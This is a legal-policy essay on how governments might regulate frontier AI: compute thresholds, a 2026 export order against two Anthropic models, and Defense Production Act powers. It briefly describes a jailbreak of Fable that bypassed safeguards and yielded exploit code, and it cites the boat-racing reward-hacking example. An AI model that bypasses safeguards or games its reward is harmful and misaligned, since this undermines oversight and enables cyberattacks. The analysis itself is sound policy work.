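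**Company revenue.** Revenue is easy to verify, and a high threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. But a start-up can train a powerful model with investors' money before it sells anything. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) tries to close this gap. It would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that meet this test.

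**Intent.** A law could prohibit research that aims at AGI. Prosecutors would have evidence at first, because several companies have told investors and the public that AGI is their goal. After the law passed, companies would stop writing this down, and they could call the same project a scientific assistant. The law would also not cover a lab that built AGI by accident.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* discusses which work should count. The definition should hold up when companies rename or rearrange their activities, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both tests but would also restrict safety research. They exempt some kinds of work, but would rather restrict a harmless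 activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up progress. That preference suits a voluntary commitment better than a criminal law, where courts resolve doubts in favour of the accused.

### Governance misspecification

Each of these triggers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger that lawmakers care about. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, researchers at the Institute for Law and AI use the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. They take the idea from machine learning. For example, OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

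An imperfect proxy can still make a good rule. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but everyone can apply it, unlike a rule to "drive safely". A rule is misspecified only when its proxy matches its purpose so poorly that the rule is useless or harmful.

That happened to US export controls on supercomputers. The government wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and to 7,000 million in 1996, and by the end of 2000 it stood at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed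 most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines would have worked. The government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

Fixed compute thresholds for AI have two problems. As computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier will cross the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes this complaint about Anthropic's bill, which classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He says the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers train dangerous models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but make the second worse. A revenue condition like the one in Anthropic's framework would protect most start-ups from a low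 threshold, but it would also exempt any start-up that built something dangerous.

The institute's researchers recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and updating the rule quickly. A statement of purpose helps when words are unclear, but it cannot bring 9 x 10^25 within a rule that applies only above 10^26. Courts have followed clear words even when doing so defeated the law's purpose. A 1992 statute on home taping made manufacturers of digital music recorders pay royalties, but its definition left out music stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court ruled against them while conceding that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

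The power to change the number therefore matters more than the statement of purpose. Under California's SB 53, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Even a regulator that can act quickly may fall behind. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits, and the department took a year to extend the rule to the new versions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that regulators should build in ways to detect when their own measures are failing, since any metric gets worse once people optimise for it.

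### A model just below the threshold

An invented model shows how this plays out in a statute. A common approximation for training compute is:

**operations ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. If a model has 500 billion parameters (5 x 10^11) and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens (3 x 10^13), the total is about 6 x 5 x 10^11 x 3 x 10^13, or 9 x 10^25 operations, which is 10 per cent below a threshold of 10^26.

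Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the correct figure in the formula is the number of active parameters. An official who used the full count could overestimate the compute several times over.

The result also depends on what the law counts. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) or other material changes by the developer. If reinforcement learning took another 1.5 x 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.05 x 10^26 and the law would cover the model. Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act also count the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if a model of the same size had generated 12 trillion of the training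 tokens, that would add 1.2 x 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not mention this compute, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to leave it out.

Suppose the total, with everything included, is 9 x 10^25. The table compares two possible developers: a large company with $2 billion in AI revenue, and a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending.

| Rule | Test | Large company | Start-up |
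|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; some duties also depend on revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, stricter rules for general-purpose models | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Not covered |
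| Revenue test alone | More than $500 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Capability test alone | Dangerous result in a test | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

The revenue condition in the two state laws does not bring the model under them, because it applies in addition to the compute threshold, not as an alternative. The EU rule is more flexible. A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law is meant to address, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as covered if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

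Many real models are in the same position. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released previously secret data on the training of the company's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

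IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own misses capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect his company more than most others.

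Days earlier, Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, which would make a 10^25 threshold 100 times too low, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For most of the 2026 Claude models, the gap is less than tenfold. His figure may still be right for other companies, which generally keep their compute secret. A compute threshold is easy to audit in principle, but a legislature that sets one without requiring companies to disclose their compute has to guess how much they use.

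Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions matter. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. He guesses that one of its less powerful model lines has about 450 billion active parameters and was trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. By the formula above, that comes to about 7.3 x 10^25, close to the figure for the invented model. If he is right, the 10^26 threshold still covers the strongest models, but only until other developers learn the same methods.

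### Measures that could replace a compute threshold

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is lower when it predicts better. Companies would agree on a series of limits on the loss, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a good candidate for one such measure. Unlike compute, the loss reflects improvements in algorithms.

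Kaplan uses the loss in his own research but objects to using it as a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss. A company could lower its score on a broad capability test only by making its product worse or cheating, which an auditor is more likely to catch. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure is adopted, but anyone can check the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 against the published figures.

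*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes keeping compute as the measure but applying it to the whole company. Developers would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year. This fits Kaplan's observation that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though a single training run needs less of it. But an auditor would have to classify thousands of experiments, and companies would dispute how the largest ones were classified.

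Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models and how much of a company's research AI does, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. A statute could use a low compute threshold to decide when a developer must notify an agency, and a capability test to decide whether the agency may restrict the model. With a notice threshold of 10^25, the developer of the invented model would have to report it no later than one ninth of the way through training, and testers could examine it at intervals after that. If the threshold turned out to be too low, the usual result would be an unnecessary test rather than an unjustified ban. The statute would also have to make developers of open-weight models wait for the test result before publishing the weights.

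## Relying on an existing power: the 2026 export order against two AI models

No federal statute of this kind exists yet, so an official who wants to stop a model has to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed a wide range of existing powers that might let the government track or license AI hardware, the training of frontier models and the release of those models. They concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation, but several of the powers they found could provide part of that oversight.

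| Power | What it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Chips, software and technical information that go abroad or to foreign nationals | Domestic activity and published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Transactions involving a foreign country or national during a declared emergency | Personal communications and "informational materials" |
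| Defense Production Act | Reports from companies; priority for government orders | Presidents have mostly used it to speed up production, not to restrain it |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Practices of companies that sell to the government | A company can give up the contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices, case by case | An awkward tool for weapons risks, since its purpose is consumer protection |
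| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closure or seizure of certain electronic devices in a war or emergency, perhaps including data centres | No president has used it, and courts may reject the wide reading |
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosure of nuclear weapons data, which a model might be able to produce | Hard to show in advance that a developer had reason to expect harm |

Congress tied each of these powers to something other than AI, such as a border, a government contract or a misled consumer, so officials can use the power only in cases that involve that thing. To check whether a power authorizes a measure, a lawyer splits the law's text into conditions and compares each one with the facts, and the measure has to meet them all. Most such laws specify which items they cover, what conduct they restrict and by whom, what an official must find first, what procedure the official must follow,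 and what is exempt.

Bullock and colleagues expected the government to make more use of export controls and thought free speech would be the main legal obstacle. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two AI models two years later, the first difficulty was more basic than free speech, because it was not clear that anyone had exported anything.

### The order and its withdrawal

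Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. When prompted this way, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

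At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

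Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter granting partial relief. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July.

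### The letter and the two provisions behind it

Anthropic had received an "is informed" letter, a private notice that Commerce can use instead of publishing a regulation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used one in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are fairly common in the semiconductor trade, where they concern dealings with specific parties. Anthropic's letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

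Commerce cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item need not be on any control list, which makes the regulation convenient for a new kind of product. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk.

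The difficulty is that the order treated a Canadian lawyer the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The government could answer that foreign agents lie about who they are, so they would evade a ban limited to the listed countries. That is a good reason to require strict identity checks for all customers, but a weaker one for refusing people who have passed them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

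The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on a list of hostile countries. But it applies to technology that officials have identified under the preceding subsection, which requires an interagency process and public comment. A challenger would question whether officials had completed those steps for a model that had been on the market for three days.

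During that process, officials must also consider how far the technology has developed in other countries and whether a control would limit its spread. This matters because the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak added to anyone's abilities. David Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other laboratories could repeat the test.

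In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) uses the dispute to distinguish two theories of control. Under an incremental-risk theory, the government restricts a model only if it materially expands what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based theory, a sensitive capability is enough, even if rival models have it too. Hoefer sees a real case for the capability-based theory, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer, since the agency doesn't have to track what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so the theory would let BIS restrict almost any of them. The factors in section 4817 point towards the incremental-risk theory. Section 744.22 leaves more room for the capability-based theory, because its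 only criterion is the risk of diversion.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers of items within BIS's jurisdiction. A model's weights are the clearest candidate for such an item. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Its letter to Anthropic named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

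An American company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the country. It can also export technology or source code by releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country (a **deemed export**). For example, an engineering firm in Boston that shows controlled turbine drawings to a Brazilian employee has exported them to Brazil.

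The order has a strong legal basis for some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer from India who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, and giving her that access is probably a release. A customer, by contrast, sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

The regulations and BIS's past readings of them mostly count against calling that a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because the technology must actually be revealed. A customer can use Fable for a year without learning anything about its architecture.

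The rules also exclude object code from deemed exports. A compiler produces object code from human-readable source code, and computers can run it but people can barely follow it. A company may give a foreign national in the United States a complete working copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export, and a Fable user gets much less than that.

BIS has treated cloud services similarly. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a company does not export software by letting a foreign customer use it remotely, as long as the company transfers no technology or source code. For example, an architect in Lyon who rents design software running on a server in Virginia receives the drawings but not the software. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Commerce sent its letter, and the cloud industry had relied on them for years.

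In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is weak evidence for that reading, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubts, and a vote in one chamber does little to establish what a 2018 statute means. The advisory opinions are better evidence because BIS itself issued them.

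### The argument from distillation

The government's best reply is that a model's answers can gradually transfer its technology abroad. In distillation, someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model many of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. If a Chinese laboratory can acquire most of what makes Fable valuable this way, a court might think it matters little that the weights never left the country.

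The Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to make this argument and replies with the comparison to object code. An expert can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports despite this risk, so it is hard to see why the possibility of an equally laborious extraction should turn ordinary use of an AI model into a release.

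That reply works well for foreign nationals inside the United States but less well for people abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending a program to Lyon is an ordinary export, whether in source code or object code. For customers abroad, Anthropic's stronger defence would be the advisory opinions on cloud services.

The order is also broader than the distillation argument supports. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk could justify a licence requirement for bulk access, or a duty to detect and cut off suspicious accounts. It does not explain why the order required a federal licence for even a single question, such as a student in Nairobi asking Fable about chemistry homework.

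Judges would have to decide how much weight to give the government's reading of "release." *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes, but "release" is a term in a regulation, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) courts may still defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own unclear rule. They generally refuse to defer when a new interpretation would take people by surprise, and a company that had read three published opinions would have good grounds to say this one did. If a court reviewed the question in the ordinary way, Commerce would probably lose on customer access and win on the weights.

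Anthropic might also have invoked the exception for published software, which exempts software that a company has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, but it seems strained because Anthropic sold access to Fable without giving anyone a copy. The exception fits open-weight models far better, so export law may cover a closed model that its owner can monitor and switch off, but not an equally capable model that anyone can download.

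### Treating individual answers as the export

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favourable to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written on 15 June, before the letter was public. He considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but thought the legal outcome depended on whether Commerce was trying to control the weights, particular dangerous answers, or all access to the running model. He was doubtful about controlling all access, for the same reasons as the lawyers who later read the letter.

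His alternative theory is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The export regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using items that the regulations cover, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote a working attack tool for a customer in Belarus, then under this theory Anthropic would have sent controlled technology there. The government would not need to show that the customer had access to the model's weights.

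This avoids the dispute about "release", because the customer plainly receives the answer, but it doesn't match the order Commerce issued. The letter restricted the two models by name, did not mention individual answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". In export law, "required" covers only the information peculiarly responsible for giving a controlled item its controlled abilities, so a list of bugs that many other models can find would seldom qualify.

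Rozenshtein also pointed out that the theory justifies a total ban only if the developer cannot filter out the dangerous answers, which is a question of fact. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. A regulator might reasonably want a higher rate for a model that could attack a power grid, but that demand would be hard to defend for the minor vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

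Commerce could instead have used a rule that does not depend on the word "export". Bullock and colleagues describe 15 C.F.R. 744.6, which restricts what American people and companies do, wherever the item is. They need a licence to "support" the military intelligence operations of certain countries, and support includes any service they know may assist those operations. BIS can send "is informed" letters under this rule too. A letter telling Anthropic not to serve Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and to verify customers who might be fronts for them, would have had a much better legal basis and would not have taken Fable away from the rest of the world.

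### Why sanctions law fits no better

The government could also have tried sanctions. Under IEEPA, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Selling a Fable subscription to a foreigner is a transaction under any interpretation, so the government would not have to prove an export. The Treasury Department already uses these powers to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia.

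But IEEPA has an exception that the export statute lacks. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials", a category that Congress wrote with books, films and similar works in mind. When the first Trump administration used IEEPA to restrict the video app TikTok in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania issued preliminary injunctions partly on this ground, because the restrictions would have cut off the videos that users shared. An AI model's answers are at least arguably informational materials too. The government could reply that Treasury protects only works that already exist, while Fable generates its answers on request.

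It would also have needed a suitable emergency. Executive Order 13873, from 2019, concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it a poor match, since the order targets risky imports and has agencies determine which countries or people are adversaries. An emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad looks like a closer match. The Biden administration relied on it in 2024 when it proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who might be training dangerous models. Even so, Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so this route would have lacked the speed that made the export route attractive.

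Officials cannot fill these gaps by combining the two statutes. IEEPA covers "transactions", and the export rules cover "exports" and "releases". Congress granted the powers separately and with different exceptions, so Treasury's broad reading of "transactions" does not expand what counts as an "export" or "release" under Commerce's rules.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the authority granted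 by both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA.

Legion had good arguments about what "export" means, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A challenger can bring only constitutional claims or a claim that officials acted plainly outside their powers. The second is much harder to prove than an ordinary misreading of the law. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this stricter test to a Chinese textile company's argument that Commerce had no power to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court refused a preliminary injunction because any error was not obvious enough. A judge could therefore think that Commerce had misread "release" and still leave the order in force.

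The government could also have blamed Anthropic for part of the damage. The order did not forbid American employees of an American company from using Fable, and they lost access because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Legion had a more direct complaint about the effect on its Canadian employees.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. A withdrawal like this lets the government argue that the case is moot, meaning the judge has nothing left to decide. A challenger can answer that courts can still review an action the agency voluntarily stopped if the agency might repeat it. News coverage of Legion's case has not reported a ruling on mootness or on the order itself.

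Commerce also does not appear to have followed the letter with a general rule on access to AI models. On 30 June, Mayer Brown still discussed one as a possibility. BIS could place models above a stated technical level in 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified permanently. Every developer would then at least know where the limit was. Without such a rule, companies have to guess from a letter that Commerce has withdrawn without publicly giving up the legal theory behind it. Hoefer warns that one-off decisions like this can build up into a system of regulation that nobody planned.

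### Why the order worked anyway

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order, but refusing to obey it would have been reckless. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness, and the Act allows at least $300,000 for each violation. If every foreign user counted as a violation, three million users would bring the total to $900 billion, about what the company was worth at its latest valuation, as reported by Fortune (2026). No agency would expect to collect that much, but executives will not usually risk prison even if they think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning in court.

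Anthropic also had reasons to settle. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, and a long fight with the government would have alarmed investors. Officials told the company that the restrictions would end once it dealt with their security concerns, so negotiation offered a faster way to get them lifted than a lawsuit. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for weaknesses in its own models' security, to work with officials on the timing of later releases, and to tell them when it found people misusing its models. The company also promised government partners wider access to new models before release and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Most of these commitments do not appear in the letter's two provisions.

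Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI in the same month to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so and described the limit as a short-term step.

An adviser should therefore estimate how likely a company is to comply with an order separately from how likely the order is to survive in court. Advice that the power was doubtful and not worth trying would have been wrong for a client who wanted a dangerous model offline for two weeks. A client seeking a six-month halt would need to know that the company might stop negotiating and sue, and that the government would then have to defend its reading of "release" to a judge.

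The method would do much less to pause training. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. Commerce could slow the work by requiring licences for foreign employees who handle the weights, and its legal case is strongest there. But Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and would make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

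Export law gave Commerce no power over American users, who lost Fable in the worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checks at sign-up whether customers are US citizens or permanent residents could obey an identical letter and keep serving those who are.

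## Compelling an AI company or taking it over

Unlike export law, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give orders to American companies about their domestic business, so people who want the government to control AI developers usually start with it. Their proposals range from priority contracts to a single national project that would absorb the leading companies. The Act is a good legal basis for priority contracts, but it no longer allows the government to seize a company.

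### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War. Four of its seven original titles have lapsed, as Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* recounts.

| Title | Power | Status | Possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | In force | Priority access to a model or to computing time |
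| II | Requisition private property | Lapsed in 1953 | None |
| III | Lend, buy and subsidise to expand supply | In force | Money for chips, power and data centres |
| IV, V, VI | Control prices and wages, labour disputes, and credit | Lapsed | None |
| VII | Collect information; approve voluntary agreements between companies | In force | Reports on training; joint work by rivals |

Title I contains two powers that differ considerably in strength. The first lets the government require companies to fill its orders ahead of other customers'. In 2007 the Pentagon gave its highest priority rating to armoured vehicles for Iraq, and steel suppliers had to fill those orders before any others. Under the same power, an AI developer whose data centres were full would have to answer the military's requests before a bank's.

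The second power lets the president require a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. Officials used it in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that presidents have barely used allocation since then, except to redirect medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have had little occasion to set its limits.

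Nobody has tested allocation on software, and it doesn't fit software well. Rationing makes sense for goods that run out, but a company can copy a model at almost no cost. A president could more easily allocate chips and data-centre hours, which do run out. He might even slow training by finding that the military needs the chips and taking them from the companies' largest runs. An order that left the chips idle would be much harder to defend, since allocation is meant to supply the national defence.

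Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government fund companies but not compel them. Recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly when spending this money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for coal plants, power lines and part of a gas pipeline to New York, which received $42 million in October. Data centres and their power supply would easily fit the same broad interpretation.

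Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains general provisions, including the information-gathering power that President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs. It also gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they work together under a government-approved agreement. That defence would be useful if the leading developers agreed to pool their research in a national project.

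A company that wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. Those penalties are far lighter than those under export law. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that defied the judge would face much heavier penalties.

### Renewed until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it by ten weeks, to 11 December, in a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The relevant clause changes only the expiry date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), so the president kept the same powers he had when his administration threatened Anthropic in February.

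By late November lawmakers were discussing another stopgap, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). A bill that only continued funding would not extend the Act, because the Act sets its own expiry date, which Congress has to amend separately.

A lapse in the Defense Production Act would make military orders less convenient but would not stop them. The Act had lapsed when the United States was preparing for the Gulf War, and in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an order that kept priority contracts going under older laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the law that governs the draft.

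The main proposal for a longer renewal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend the DPA to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill could limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

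That limit may be weaker than it sounds. The bill inserts it into a subsection about controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, so a government lawyer could argue that it does not apply to a single order to a single AI company. Presidents can also declare national emergencies on their own authority, and dozens are in force. Someone drafting a proposal that relies on Title I should check the text Congress finally adopts, including which subsection contains the new condition.

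### Three demands on one company

The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. He said he might invoke the Defense Production Act if the company refused.

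Reports of the threat did not make clear what an order would have required. Rozenshtein points out that the legal answer depends on this, and he distinguishes three possible demands.

The government could have ordered Anthropic to supply the same Claude it sells to other customers, and to fill the government's order first. The law here is settled, since agencies already use priority orders for software and IT services. But Anthropic was willing to sell on its own terms, so priority alone would have given the Pentagon nothing it lacked.

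The government's real demand was probably that Anthropic supply Claude without usage limits, which raises the question of whether a contract's restrictions are part of the product. The government would argue that the model stays the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic would reply that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product.

The regulations favour Anthropic in letting a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but they also let the Commerce Department direct otherwise. The government could instead use the allocation power. Rozenshtein thinks the broad language about conditions in that power arguably favours the government, though he quotes Charlie Bullock as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk". The historical record favours the company, since the government has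 never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, according to Dodge, a legal expert quoted in Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon Issues Friday Deadline to AI Company Amid Cold War-Era Law Threat*.

Removing a restriction from the contract would not change how Claude behaves. If its training leads it to refuse a request to pick targets, it will still refuse. The Pentagon might then demand a version retrained without those refusals, which would raise the question of whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already make.

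Federal emergency agencies have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly but did not. By default, the regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The government's strongest textual support is the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably require more explicit language.

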